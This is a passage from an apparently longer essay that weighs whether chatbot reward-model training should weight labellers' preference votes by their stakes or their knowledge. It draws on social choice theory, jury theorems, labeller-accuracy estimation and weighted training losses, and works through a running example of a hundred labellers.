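Pollution, like money, is an awkward source of stakes. Swiss voters narrowly rejected a carbon tax in 2021, and in *If You Polluted, You're Included*, Paaske and Mainz consider what would have happened if people who stood to pay more of the tax had received more votes. They imagine "Polluter Paul", who rents the biggest truck at the airport and drives it around for fun, and his cousin "Virtuous Vera", who cycles and eats plants. Paul would have had far more say than Vera, who could have gained votes only by polluting more.

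Paaske and Mainz doubt that the problem can be solved by ignoring wrongful interests, as Angell and Huseby do when they assume a moral filter that excludes interests in harming others. Cutting Paul's weight to that of someone who pollutes only their fair share would still leave him above Vera, and if the tax pays for the damage, it is hard to say what he has done wrong. Paaske and Mainz accept that counting people's stakes in the climate itself could shift weight back to her. Chatbots raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone who earns a living by posting jokes about a minority has an unusually large stake in whether a chatbot will write them, and a developer who wants to exclude that stake has to explain why.

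### Two options: weighting maximises welfare

The welfare argument for weighting is simplest with two options. Write u(A) and u(B) for how well off the two responses would leave a person, on a scale that is the same for everyone, and weight each vote by the difference between them. Then A wins if

the sum of u(A) − u(B) over people who prefer A > the sum of u(B) − u(A) over people who prefer B.

Moving everything to the left side gives the sum of u(A) − u(B) over all voters, so A wins exactly when it gives higher total welfare than B. The developer does not need to know in advance who prefers what. As Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out, stakes give only the size of a person's interest, and the vote supplies its direction.

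In the running example, suppose that each member has ten times as much at stake as each non-member.

| | For A | For B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 members, weight 10 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 8 × 10 = 80 |
| 90 non-members, weight 1 | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 110 |

With members' votes given a weight of ten, B now wins by 110 to 80. B would win at any weight above five, because members favour B by six votes and non-members favour A by thirty.

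A single weight for the whole group works only if the members on each side have about the same amount at stake. Suppose the two members who prefer A have stakes of 30 each and the eight who prefer B have stakes of 5 each. The average is still 10, so B still wins under the group weight. But A's true total is 60 + 60 = 120 and B's is 40 + 30 = 70.

The argument also assumes that people vote for what is better for themselves. Labellers are instead asked which response is better, and some may already have considered whom it would hurt. Suppose that A would suit all ninety non-members slightly better, and that thirty of them chose B only for the minority's sake. A's true total is then 20 + 90 = 110 and B's is 80. The weighted count gives the reverse because it counts the members' stakes twice, once through the weights and again through those thirty votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think public-spirited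 votes do little harm because they tend to strengthen the better option, but this is true only when voters judge the common good correctly.

Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers leaving the weighting entirely to voters. Each citizen would make a claim on her own behalf and then weigh everyone's claims by how much the decision affects them, and all votes would count equally. For labelling, this would mean asking all hundred labellers to consider what the response means for the minority and then letting the majority decide. A developer could use this method or weight the votes, but should know whether labellers are already considering what others have at stake before multiplying anyone's vote.

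### More than two options

With three or more options, majorities can go round in a circle: one prefers X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that weighting votes by stakes can prevent this if every pair of options has its own set of weights. Each pairwise vote then favours the option with the higher total of welfare (adjusted by f), so the results cannot go round in a circle. This requires a separate estimate of everyone's stakes for every pair.

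Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, ask how much a developer or a city could achieve with less information, just one number per voter for the whole election. Their example is a proposal to allow taller buildings. Of every hundred residents, ten are renters at risk of losing their homes, who would each gain 100 units of welfare if it passed. The other ninety are homeowners, who would each gain 1 unit if it failed. Ninety people vote against the proposal, although passing it would produce 1,000 units and rejecting it only 90. If each vote is weighted by the voter's stakes, the proposal passes by 1,000 to 90.

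Distortion measures such failures as the worst-case ratio between the total welfare of the best option and that of the option a rule picks. In the housing vote the ratio is about 11. Without information about stakes, the worst case has no limit for any deterministic rule, one that always picks the same winner from the same votes. If half the voters prefer X and half prefer Y, the rule might pick X even though each Y supporter would gain 1 unit of welfare from Y and each X supporter would gain only a thousandth of a unit from X. Y is then a thousand times better than X, and the ratio grows without limit as the X supporters' gain shrinks towards zero.

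Under plurality, each voter names a favourite and the option with the most votes wins. Weighting votes by stakes lowers the limit for this rule to m, the number of options. The proof has three steps.

- Weight each vote by how much welfare the voter would get from her favourite. No option can produce more welfare than the sum of these weights, since nobody gets more from any option than from her favourite.
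- The winner has at least 1/m of the total weight behind it, because m options share the weight and the winner has the largest share.
- The winner's supporters get their full weight in welfare when it wins. Its total welfare is therefore at least 1/m of the highest possible total.

No deterministic rule with one stakes number per voter can guarantee better than a factor of m − 1. Suppose the voters form m − 1 equal groups, each with its own favourite, and all share the same second choice. Everyone may like the second choice as much as their favourite or get nothing from it, and the rankings and suitably chosen stakes can be the same in both cases. If the rule picks the second choice, the winner may be worthless to everyone, but if it picks anything else, voters may get only 1/(m − 1) of the total benefit the second choice would have given them.

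Distortion can be lower if the rule may draw the winner by lottery. Flanigan and colleagues show that one such rule, Stable Lottery, keeps distortion to the order of √m when it uses stakes, and that no randomised rule can do much better. Randomised rules that ignore stakes can do no better than the order of m. With a hundred options, leaving aside constant factors, that is a distortion of about 10 with stakes and 100 without.

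These guarantees do not extend to Borda count. Suppose there are four options, W, X, Y and Z. A third of the voters put X first, a third Y and a third Z, and all of them put W second. W wins under Borda. It also beats each of the others two to one in a direct vote, so it wins under Copeland too. If everyone cares only about their favourite, W produces no welfare. Weighting by stakes does not change the result, because everyone has the same stakes. Reward-model training roughly follows Borda, or Copeland if it uses majority labels, so adding stakes weights to it would not provide the guarantee.

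Flanigan and colleagues stress that this is a worst case, and that in practice such rules may often pick an option that many people rank first. The bound of m is of little use for a chatbot, which can choose from an enormous number of responses. The results show more clearly why a single weight per person is too crude when there are many options, since it leaves out how much people like their second and third choices.

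### Errors in the stakes

Flanigan and colleagues also prove that rough estimates of stakes are still useful. If the estimates overstate some people's stakes by up to a factor δ compared with others', the worst-case distortion grows by at most the same factor. Overstating a person's stakes by a factor of three has the same effect on the vote as tripling all her utilities, and this cannot change any option's total welfare by more than a factor of three.

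In the housing example, any weight above nine for the renters gets the proposal passed, so the city could estimate their stakes at 10 instead of 100 and still decide correctly. The running example has less room for error. If members had four times as much at stake as non-members, A would have the higher total, 68 to 62, and a developer who used a weight of ten would wrongly choose B. But the loss would be small, about a tenth of B's total. If ten were the right weight, equal counting would lose more, because it would choose A, with a total of 80, over B, with 110.

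In terms of welfare, counting everyone equally also relies on an estimate, namely that everyone has the same amount at stake. This estimate has the advantage that interest groups can't argue over it, but for the housing vote it is wrong by a factor of 100.

Organisers of public consultations have already acted on estimates of this kind. Flanigan and colleagues mention a deliberative poll in Australia on reconciliation between Indigenous and other Australians. The organisers deliberately over-represented Indigenous people, who are a very small part of the population, in some of the discussion groups.

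### When nobody knows the stakes

When nobody can estimate stakes even roughly, or the public would not accept an official list of who has more at stake, Flanigan and colleagues propose putting several elections on one ballot and letting voters decide how much weight to place on each. The squares of a voter's weights may add up to at most 1. A voter with stakes of 3 in one election and 4 in another does best with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, which are proportional to the stakes and reach this limit exactly (0.36 + 0.64 = 1). If the limit applied to the weights themselves instead of their squares, the same voter would do best by putting all the weight on the election with the higher stakes.

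This is close to Goodin and Tanasoca's fixed quantum, since everyone has the same budget and uses it where they have most at stake. It also has the same limitation, which is that a person with high stakes in every election gets no larger a budget than a person with low stakes in all of them. Goodin and Tanasoca regard that equality as the point of voting, but Flanigan and colleagues treat it as an error that organisers can reduce by choosing the issues well. They suggest putting a question about public transport on the same ballot as one about potholes, so that people with and without cars each have something important to decide.

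If voters' total stakes differ by at most a factor δ, distortion in each election is at most δm². The proof assumes that voters rank the options honestly, know nothing about how others will vote, and believe that doubling their weight in an election doubles their chance of deciding it.

There is a little evidence that people give more votes to the issues that matter most to them when they can. Dimdins, Montgomery and Norell (2011), in *Egalitarian vs. proportional voting in various contexts*, had 30 psychology students in Stockholm vote on ten local issues, once with a single vote per issue and twice with votes they could move between issues. The students moved votes to the two issues they rated most important, although no result changed. They considered all three systems about equally fair. When they later saw the results without knowing which system had produced them, they thought the movable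 votes reflected their opinions slightly better (7.0 and 6.9 out of 10, against 6.5). In a second experiment, 102 Latvian students judged schemes that gave more votes to residents with more at stake in a building project, and liked them better when they had more information about the stakes. Such small student samples show only that people can understand the idea and don't immediately reject it.

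A developer could give each labeller a fixed total weight to spread over a batch of prompts, so that the developer would not have to decide which groups a response affects. But the labellers would have to spread the weight according to what the people they represent have at stake, and a contractor in a hurry may instead put it on whatever annoys her.

### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

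Stakes of ten to one mean that a member gains or loses ten times as much as a non-member. This comparison requires a common scale for different people's welfare. Labellers' choices cannot provide one, because a labeller would rank every response in the same order even if all her gains and losses became ten times as large.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that their theorem depends on such comparisons. They would base the comparisons on a theory of justice, which gives a public account of what makes a life go well, so that nobody can gain votes by claiming to feel more than others do. Angell and Huseby's argument from autonomy needs comparisons too. To set weights, they would have to know how many of each person's interests a decision affects, how important those interests are to that person, and how much the decision affects them.

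Equal counting avoids these comparisons only under some justifications. *Democracy beyond majoritarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes "one man, one vote" as a political decision to put everyone on the same scale of utility. Flanigan and colleagues prove a more exact version of this claim. If everyone's utilities add up to the same total, a voting rule has the same worst-case distortion as it would if utilities could differ freely and each vote were weighted by the voter's total. So anyone who defends equal votes because they produce the most welfare assumes that people have equal stakes. Christiano's defence avoids that assumption because it does not rest on welfare.

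The comparison is easier for some responses than for others. In the running example, a developer only has to judge whether members have more than five times as much at stake as non-members. They clearly do if the prompt asks about an inherited disease that occurs almost only in that minority. If the prompt asks for a mildly tasteless joke, that claim would be hard to defend, and on this argument A should keep its win.

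## The case for weighting by who knows the harm best

A member's vote may also deserve extra weight because she is more likely to be right. She may recognise an insult that others miss, or know what tends to follow a certain kind of joke. This reason would hold even if everybody had the same amount at stake.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, give two reasons for asking members of the group targeted by a possibly offensive text what they think of it. They would be "the group most affected", and they probably have "the most relevant lived experience" of the harm. Fleisig and colleagues, who built a system to predict members' ratings, had little need to separate these reasons, because for hate speech both usually favour the same people. But a developer choosing a group weight does need to separate them, because they lead to different weights and sometimes change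 which response wins.

### What members may know

Knowledge of language is the easiest kind to demonstrate. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2019 study of gang-related tweets, in which experts who knew the community's language made better-informed judgements than labellers without that knowledge. In an experiment from the same year, labellers were less likely to find a text in African-American English offensive if researchers told them about the dialect or said that the author was probably black. So a sentence of explanation may give outsiders some of what members already know.

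The claim about experience has a longer history in standpoint theory, which feminist writers such as Dorothy Smith and Nancy Hartsock developed in the 1970s and 1980s, partly from Marxist ideas. As Milanovich (2025) explains in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, people's position in society shapes what they notice. Overnight workers, for example, know how few coffee shops are open at midnight. People in a marginalised position can also develop a critical understanding of their society through political or intellectual struggle. This understanding, called a standpoint, gives them an advantage over other people on some questions.

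People gain a standpoint through struggle, not just by belonging to a group. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, calls it implausible that marginalised people automatically know better, since some of them accept the ideologies that oppress them. Standpoint theory in its classic form therefore doesn't justify extra weight for every member of a group. It might justify extra weight for members who have achieved a standpoint, but the developer would need a way to identify them.

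Liam Kofi Bright distrusts any such test. In a line that Milanovich quotes, he worries that achieving a standpoint means coming "to agree with what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (Bright, 2024) argues that under conditions common in real oppression, others should defer to the simple majority view of the people being marginalised. In the running example, that majority favours B by eight to two. Milanovich objects that a group's majority may have absorbed the prejudices that standpoint theory set out to criticise.

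Even a developer who agrees with Bright has to find out what the majority of a group thinks, and a few labellers may not represent it. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), an interview with the philosopher, summarises his complaint that such deference caricatures marginalised people and gives too much power to the elite among them. With a chatbot, that power would go to whichever members of the group happened to do contract work online.

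Epistocracy gives people a say in proportion to their competence. John Stuart Mill's extra vote for graduates is an early version. Keeling (2025), in *Standpoints, Knowledge, and Power*, describes the usual objection that a test of political knowledge would take votes from women and ethnic minorities, who tend to score lower on such tests than white men. She then proposes an epistocracy based on knowledge of disadvantage and oppression, which would put the least privileged in charge. Whoever decides what counts as knowledge therefore decides which groups gain. In labelling, the question can at least be narrower, such as who can tell whether a particular word is an insult.

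### From accuracy to weights

The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same chance p of being right, with p above one half, and voters make their mistakes independently, then a majority is more likely to be right the more people vote, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. Grofman, Owen and Feld note in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (1983) that when thirteen voters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right more than 99% of the time. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

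When some voters are more accurate than others, equal votes waste information. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. A voter who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to choose A if A is correct as if B is, so her vote for A multiplies the odds on A by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the votes are independent, these factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the option with the larger sum of weights is more likely to be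 correct.

| Chance of being right | Effect of one vote on the odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | × 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 50% | × 1 | 0 |
| 60% | × 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 80% | × 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | × 9 | 2.20 |

A labeller who guesses at random gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because her vote for A is evidence for B.

Shapley and Grofman illustrate the gain with five voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. One of the best voters deciding alone would be right 90% of the time, but an equal vote of all five would be right only 87.7% of the time. With the best weights, the group would be right 92.7% of the time. Under these weights, the two better voters decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

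In the running example, if members are right 80% of the time and non-members 60%, the group weight is 1.39/0.41, or about 3.4.

| | For A | For B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 members, weight 3.4 | 6.8 | 27.4 |
| 90 non-members, weight 1 | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 66.8 | 57.4 |

A still wins, whereas B won the same vote by 110 to 80 when the stakes were ten to one. A developer who accepts both arguments for weighting members can therefore find that the arguments lead to different choices of response.

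However, B would win if non-members were right 55% of the time instead of 60%, which would make the group weight 6.9. B would also win if non-members stayed at 60% and members were right more than about 88% of the time. A developer would therefore have to know both accuracies quite precisely for this particular kind of question.

### Shared mistakes

The formula also assumes that labellers err independently, and having them work separately doesn't ensure this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistake because they share evidence, concepts or a language. If most non-members learned a slur as harmless slang, they will misjudge it in the same way, and ninety of their labels will add little information beyond what ten would provide.

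Something like this seems to have happened in the hundred votes. If A were correct and each member had an independent 80% chance of choosing it, two or fewer of the ten would choose A about once in 13,000 comparisons. If B were correct and each non-member had an independent 60% chance of choosing it, sixty or more of the ninety would choose A about once in 3.4 million. The votes are very unlikely in either case, so the model is probably wrong. One group may share a mistake, the accuracies may be wrong for this prompt, or the two groups may be judging different things.

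When voters tend to make the same mistakes, Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing them into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then treating each bloc as one voter with its own accuracy and weight. With only two blocs, the more accurate one always decides. If the majority of members is right 80% of the time and the majority of non-members 60%, B wins, although A won with the same two figures when all hundred labellers erred independently. So the result can depend as much on how far non-members make the same mistakes as on how accurate each of them is.

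### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Developers rarely know how accurate their labellers are. A common remedy, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, is to estimate accuracy from agreement:

1. Take the majority label as a first guess at the true answer to each question.
2. Estimate each labeller's accuracy from how often she gives those answers.
3. Work out the probable answers again, giving accurate labellers more weight.
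4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

A simpler version scores people by how often they agree with the majority. Grofman and colleagues compare this to marking a true-or-false exam without an answer key. The method works well if most people are usually right and make different mistakes. But when the majority shares an error and a minority is right, it gives the minority lower scores.

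Suppose that eight in ten members recognise a set of slurs and the majority of all labellers does not. On comparisons involving those slurs, members agree with the majority only 20% of the time. Their weight, estimated from those comparisons alone, is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so the method treats a member's vote for the right response as evidence for the wrong one. If these comparisons are a tenth of the data, and members agree with the majority 80% of the time on the rest, their estimated overall accuracy is 74%. This still gives them too little weight on the comparisons they know most about.

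More rounds of estimation may not fix this. In the simplest version of the model, reversing every supposed correct answer and changing each labeller's accuracy from p to 1 − p leaves the probability of the observed votes unchanged. The two versions therefore can't be distinguished from the votes alone, and starting from the majority label tends to favour the one in which the majority is right.

Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, extended the method to groups of labellers. In one set of Wikipedia comments, native English speakers marked 16.9% as toxic and other labellers marked 11.8%. The team had no true labels, so they measured each labeller's errors against the majority label, and their own method also started from the majority. Native speakers may be oversensitive, or they may catch insults that others miss. If they do catch more, measuring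 errors against the majority label counts their correct labels as errors whenever other labellers outvote them.

A developer can avoid this circularity by testing labellers on questions whose answers don't come from a vote, such as what a slang term means to the people who use it. Shapley and Grofman mention using past records of accuracy, where they exist, and letting voters rate one another's competence. Ratings from other labellers would bring back the original problem if most raters were outside the affected group.

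### When there is no fact to know

All of this assumes that there is a correct answer. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. Nitzan and Paroush also assume that voters have identical objectives, as in their example of three department heads who run a firm together. Labellers who want different things from a chatbot don't meet that assumption. Fleisig and colleagues themselves say that only some disagreement arises because the dissenters are better informed or more affected.

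Some disputes involve a fact, such as whether a word is a slur or whether a response repeats a false claim about a religion, but whether a chatbot should tell a tasteless joke may not be a factual question. Before assigning labellers accuracies on that question, a developer would have to define what makes an answer correct.

Shapley and Grofman suggest that where no choice is correct in itself, "correct" can mean whatever a majority of an infinitely large electorate would choose. By that definition, if the hundred labellers are a representative sample, A is very probably correct and the eight members who chose B made a mistake. A labeller's accuracy then measures how often she agrees with most people, so members who often dissent would get less weight than anyone else.

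The developer could instead define the correct response as the one that most members prefer. The ten members' votes then serve as a small poll. If they split eight to two for B, someone who began with no expectation either way could be about 97% sure that most members prefer B. Non-members' votes would matter only as guesses about what members prefer. But this settles the dispute by definition, and the developer still has to explain why members' reactions should decide it. The obvious reason is that the joke affects members more, which is the argument from stakes again. Members' knowledge of their own reactions can't be the reason, since non-members know their own reactions just as well.

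Bachmann and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey of labelling. They think weighting labellers by estimated reliability suits tasks with a true label to recover, and that keeping the whole distribution of labels makes more sense when the right label is subjective.

### Whom each argument favours

Even where there is a fact, the people who know most about a harm may not be the people it falls on.

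| Labeller | Weight by stakes | Weight by knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A linguist from outside the minority who studies slurs against it | Low | High |
| A member who knows the slurs but lives where nobody uses them | Low | High |
| A patient comparing two explanations of a treatment for her disease | High | Possibly low |

If the linguist is right 90% of the time, her vote should count about 1.6 times as much as that of a member who is right 80% of the time. The argument from knowledge therefore supports testing what labellers know, and using group membership as a rough substitute when no test is available. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have the linguist persuade the others instead of giving her extra votes. A developer could do this by showing labellers a short note from her before they judge. The note would make them more accurate if she is right, but would tend to lead them all into the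 same mistake if she is wrong.

The reverse is true for patients with the inherited disease from the previous section. They have far more at stake than anyone else, but a specialist who is right 90% of the time about the medical facts should count 5.4 times as much as a patient who is right 60% of the time. It would make sense to ask the specialist whether each explanation is true, and to ask patients which risks and side effects they would accept.

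Sometimes the arguments from stakes and from knowledge both apply to one question of fact, such as whether response A would hurt the minority. Shapley and Grofman note that if one option is more desirable in advance, the group should require a larger majority for the other, while each person's weight should still depend only on her accuracy. Suppose that giving A would reduce welfare by ten units if it is harmful, and that giving B instead would reduce welfare by one unit if A is harmless. B is the better choice whenever the chance that A is harmful exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. If minority members are right 80% of the time, everyone else is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance implied by the hundred votes is about 2%, so the developer should still choose A. Multiplying the stakes weight by the knowledge weight would give each minority member 34 votes,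 and B would win by 302 to 128.

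## How the weighting would be built into training

Whatever reason a developer has for a group weight, it changes the chatbot only if it enters the loss that training reduces. That takes five steps:

1. Collect several labellers' judgements of each comparison, along with the facts that show which groups each labeller belongs to.
2. Work out from the prompt and both responses which group, if any, the comparison affects.
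3. Choose a group weight for that comparison.
4. Multiply each member's loss by the weight and fit the reward model.
5. Check that the weights had the intended effect on the trained model.

The first two steps overlap, because a developer who already knows that a comparison affects a minority group can make sure some of the group's members judge it.

### Matching labellers to comparisons

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) gives one example of the records a developer would need. It ranks chatbots by asking people which of two they prefer, and it records each person's age, ethnicity and politics. It extends the Bradley–Terry model so that, for a given person, one chatbot's advantage over another is the difference between the chatbots' general scores plus the difference between their adjustments for that person's groups. Someone who reports two ethnicities gets the average of the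 two adjustments. The project then combines the groups in census proportions, so it counts people equally, but the same records could support group weights. Deciding what to ask labellers is harder, because a developer would need to know their religion to weight preferences about a joke on religion, and their medical history for a question about an inherited disease.

Detecting the group is easy when a text names it. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested six configurations of models that choose an answer from a fixed list. All six scored above 0.92 out of 1 at identifying which of seven groups a short, specially constructed text referred to. Every text referred to one of the groups, so the models never had to decide whether a group was involved.

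The target group is harder to identify in messier texts. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) used social media posts and machine-written texts, with 24 possible answers, including "no target". The best model was right 76% of the time. Even the six students who labelled the texts agreed only moderately about the target (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). When the task was to pick a broad category, GPT-4o sometimes confused "ethnicity" with "no target", which would be a serious mistake here. If the detector misses the minority in the running example, everyone keeps a weight of one and A wins. If it finds a group where there is none, some labellers get extra influence for no reason.

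Both tests were about whom a text refers to, but a response can also affect people nobody mentions, such as the students who never hear about the Pell Grant. A later section discusses what "affected" should mean.

### The weighted loss

Write c for a comparison and i for a labeller who judged it. The weight w(i, c) is the group weight if i belongs to the group that c affects, and 1 otherwise. W(c) is the sum of these weights over everyone who judged c. The weighted loss is

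L = the sum over c of [1 / W(c)] × the sum over i of w(i, c) × ℓ(i, c),

where ℓ(i, c) = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) is the ordinary loss for that labeller's choice. Dividing by W(c) normalises the weights, so that every comparison has the same total influence however many members judged it.

The best-fitting score gap follows the earlier formula but uses the weighted share instead of the plain one. If q is B's weighted share, the gap is ln(q / (1 − q)) in B's favour.

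Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, as Eckman and colleagues note about their own, so their method of copying judgements also works for fractional weights. To apply the weight of 3.4 from the previous section, a developer could include each member's judgement 17 times and each non-member's five times.

Researchers already train with unequal weights for other purposes. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) computes a weight for each pair of answers in a public dataset, then retrains a reward model with those weights so that the model relies less on surface cues that tend to accompany the preferred answer.

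*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison by how likely its label is to match the true preference. A label with a weight of 1 counts in full, one with a weight of one half has no effect, and one with a lower weight counts as evidence for the other response. The method assumes that most labels are reliable and lowers the weights of those that don't fit the rest. If most labellers are outside the affected group, the labels that don't fit may be the members', so the reliability weights could cancel the group weights if a developer used both.

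### The hundred labellers, weighted

In the running example, a group weight of g gives A a total of 2g + 60 and B a total of 8g + 30, so B wins only if g is above five.

| Group weight | For A | For B | Score gap | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 38 | 0.49 for A | 100 |
| 5 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 58 |
| 9 | 78 | 102 | 0.27 for B | 36 |
| 34 | 128 | 302 | 0.86 for B | 16 |

The weight of 34 came from multiplying the stakes weight by the knowledge weight. At a weight of 9, the ten members together count as much as the ninety non-members, which gives B about 57% of the weighted vote. The best-fitting gap is then ln(102/78), or about 0.27 in B's favour.

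The last step of training can magnify this gap, just as it magnified A's lead before. If the chatbot began equally likely to give either response, it ends up giving B 57% of the time when β is 1 and about 94% when β is 10. A developer who wants a compromise between the groups therefore has to choose β as carefully as the group weight.

The weights also have to go onto individual labels, since a majority label leaves no members' votes to multiply.

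### Two ways the weights can go wrong

If the developer saves money by collecting one label per comparison, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, normalising the weights within each comparison cancels their effect. A member's label gets a weight of 9/9 and a non-member's gets 1/1, both of which equal 1.

Leaving out the division by W(c) creates a different problem, because a comparison then counts for more if a member of the minority happens to judge it. If members judged a hundred of a thousand comparisons that affect the minority, a group weight of nine would give those hundred as much total influence as the other nine hundred, though they are no more important. If members happened to judge mostly jokes about food, and non-members mostly jokes about religion, the reward model would learn a lot about members' taste in food jokes and little about what they think of the religious ones. Assigning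 comparisons at random evens out such accidents when there are enough comparisons, but may not when there are only a few hundred.

Collecting several labels per comparison helps, but the choice of labellers still matters. If the developer draws five at random from a pool in which a tenth are members, 59% of the comparisons will have no member, and the weights will have no effect on them. When one of the five is a member, she has 9/13 of the total weight and outvotes the other four. Across many comparisons that divide people as A and B do, B's normalised share would average about 47%, so A would still win. With the same weight, B gets 57% when all hundred labellers vote.

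The simplest remedy is to assign three members of the minority and three non-members to every comparison that affects the minority, which would give the two groups equal influence on each comparison without further weighting.

### Whether the weights survive training

Weights can also have little effect on large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affected a network early in training, but that this effect faded over repeated passes through the data if the network could fit every label. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same with a set of small photographs. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) mentions earlier evidence that larger models respond less to weights than smaller ones. This is a problem for reward models, which developers usually build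 from large language models.

If a network can fit every labeller's choices, there is no conflict for the weights to settle. This is a second reason against collecting only one label per comparison, because a flexible enough network may fit all the labels by treating each pair as a separate case. When eight members and thirty non-members choose B in the same comparison and everyone else chooses A, no pair of scores can fit all their choices. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) proves for a simple linear model that the weights determine the solution on data that the model cannot fit perfectly.

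Another remedy is to replace the Bradley–Terry loss, which shrinks exponentially as the preferred response's score rises above the other's. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that, for linear classifiers, a loss that shrinks more slowly preserves the influence of the weights even when the model fits all the training data, and its experiments suggest that such losses help neural networks too. But replacing the loss is more disruptive than stopping training early, because the link to Borda count depends on the Bradley–Terry formula and a different loss would change the voting rule.

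These findings come mostly from classifiers, so a developer would have to check the reward model directly. One good test is to train a second reward model with all weights set to one and compare the two models' scores. If they give similar scores to responses that affect the minority, the weighting has failed. They should give similar scores on prompts that affect no group, and a large difference there would mean that the weights had also changed how the model scores qualities such as length and tone.

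The developer should check the size of the score gap as well as its direction. A reward model could put B ahead, as intended, but by 2 instead of 0.27, and with a high β the chatbot would then almost never give A. This is a realistic worry because the reward models in Zhang and colleagues' tests produced large gaps even for pairs of responses that labellers disagreed on.

### The cost in noise

Weighting a few people heavily makes the result less precise because it depends more on their judgements. With a group weight of nine, the effective sample size falls from 100 to 180² / (10 × 81 + 90 × 1) = 32,400/900 = 36, so the 100 judgements are about as precise as 36 equally weighted ones. By this measure the margin of error rises from about ten percentage points to about sixteen, and B's 57% is well within the range chance could produce from an even split.

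Most of this noise comes from the ten members. If two of the eight who chose B had chosen A instead, A would have won by 96 to 84. If exactly 80% of all members prefer B, about 12% of random samples of ten would still include six or fewer who prefer it. In those cases, with the non-members' votes unchanged, the developer would pick the wrong response.

Recruiting more members is a better way to give them the same influence. Fifty members and fifty non-members with equal weights would give B the same expected share, 57%, with an effective sample size of 100. This is feasible for one minority of 10% but much harder for dozens of groups, some of them tiny.

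A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so some of the noise averages out. Less of it averages out if the same ten members judge every comparison, because their personal tastes then recur throughout the data with nine times the normal weight.

### Predicting what missing members would say

A developer who can't find enough labellers from the affected group may be tempted to predict their judgements instead. Fleisig and colleagues built the closest early example of such a system in 2023. One module lists the groups that a possibly offensive text targets. Another predicts how offensive a particular labeller would find the text, from 0 to 4, based on the labeller's demographics and answers to a short survey, such as whether they have seen toxic comments online. Together, the modules predict how members of the targeted group would rate the text.

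To test the first module, the team listed the targeted groups in 100 texts by hand. The module's list matched theirs exactly for 58% of the texts and at least partly for 81%. A third of the groups it missed were racial. The full system's predictions of the targeted group's average rating were off by 0.59 points on average, against 0.76 for a baseline that used no information about the labellers. For texts that the group's members found at least somewhat offensive, both errors were larger, at 0.80 and 0.96.

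This is a real improvement, but the system is not yet good enough to weight preferences by group. It found none of the right groups for about a fifth of the texts. It rated single texts instead of comparing two responses, and its typical error of 0.59 could easily exceed the difference between two similar jokes. The labellers were all in the United States, and Fleisig and colleagues note that texts that set one group against another may be harder for the system. They intended it to flag texts for people to review, which requires less accuracy than training a chatbot on its output.

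Later work has cast doubt on where the improvement came from. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 labellers. Adding labellers' gender, age, race and education improved its predictions for labellers in the training data, but adding a unique ID number for each labeller improved them much more. Neither helped noticeably with new labellers. The model had mostly learned individuals' habits, and demographics helped mainly when a labeller's combination of traits was unusual enough to identify that person.

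In the 2023 system, demographics helped and identity numbers did not, so the two results seem to conflict. But more than nine in ten of the combinations of survey and demographic answers in its data each belonged to only one labeller, so they could have identified individual labellers. If so, the system's accuracy is weaker evidence of how well it would work for members who never labelled anything, whose views the developer is missing.

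In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found a further weakness in algorithms that predict individuals' ratings from past ratings. Across 46 datasets and 15 algorithms, predictions were worse for labellers who disagreed more with others. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the squared error by about 2.5% of the square of the rating scale's range. The effect is modest, but where members differ from a non-member majority, as eight of the ten do here, the predictions would tend to be least accurate just where the weighting is supposed to make a difference.

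### Asking a chatbot to stand in for a group

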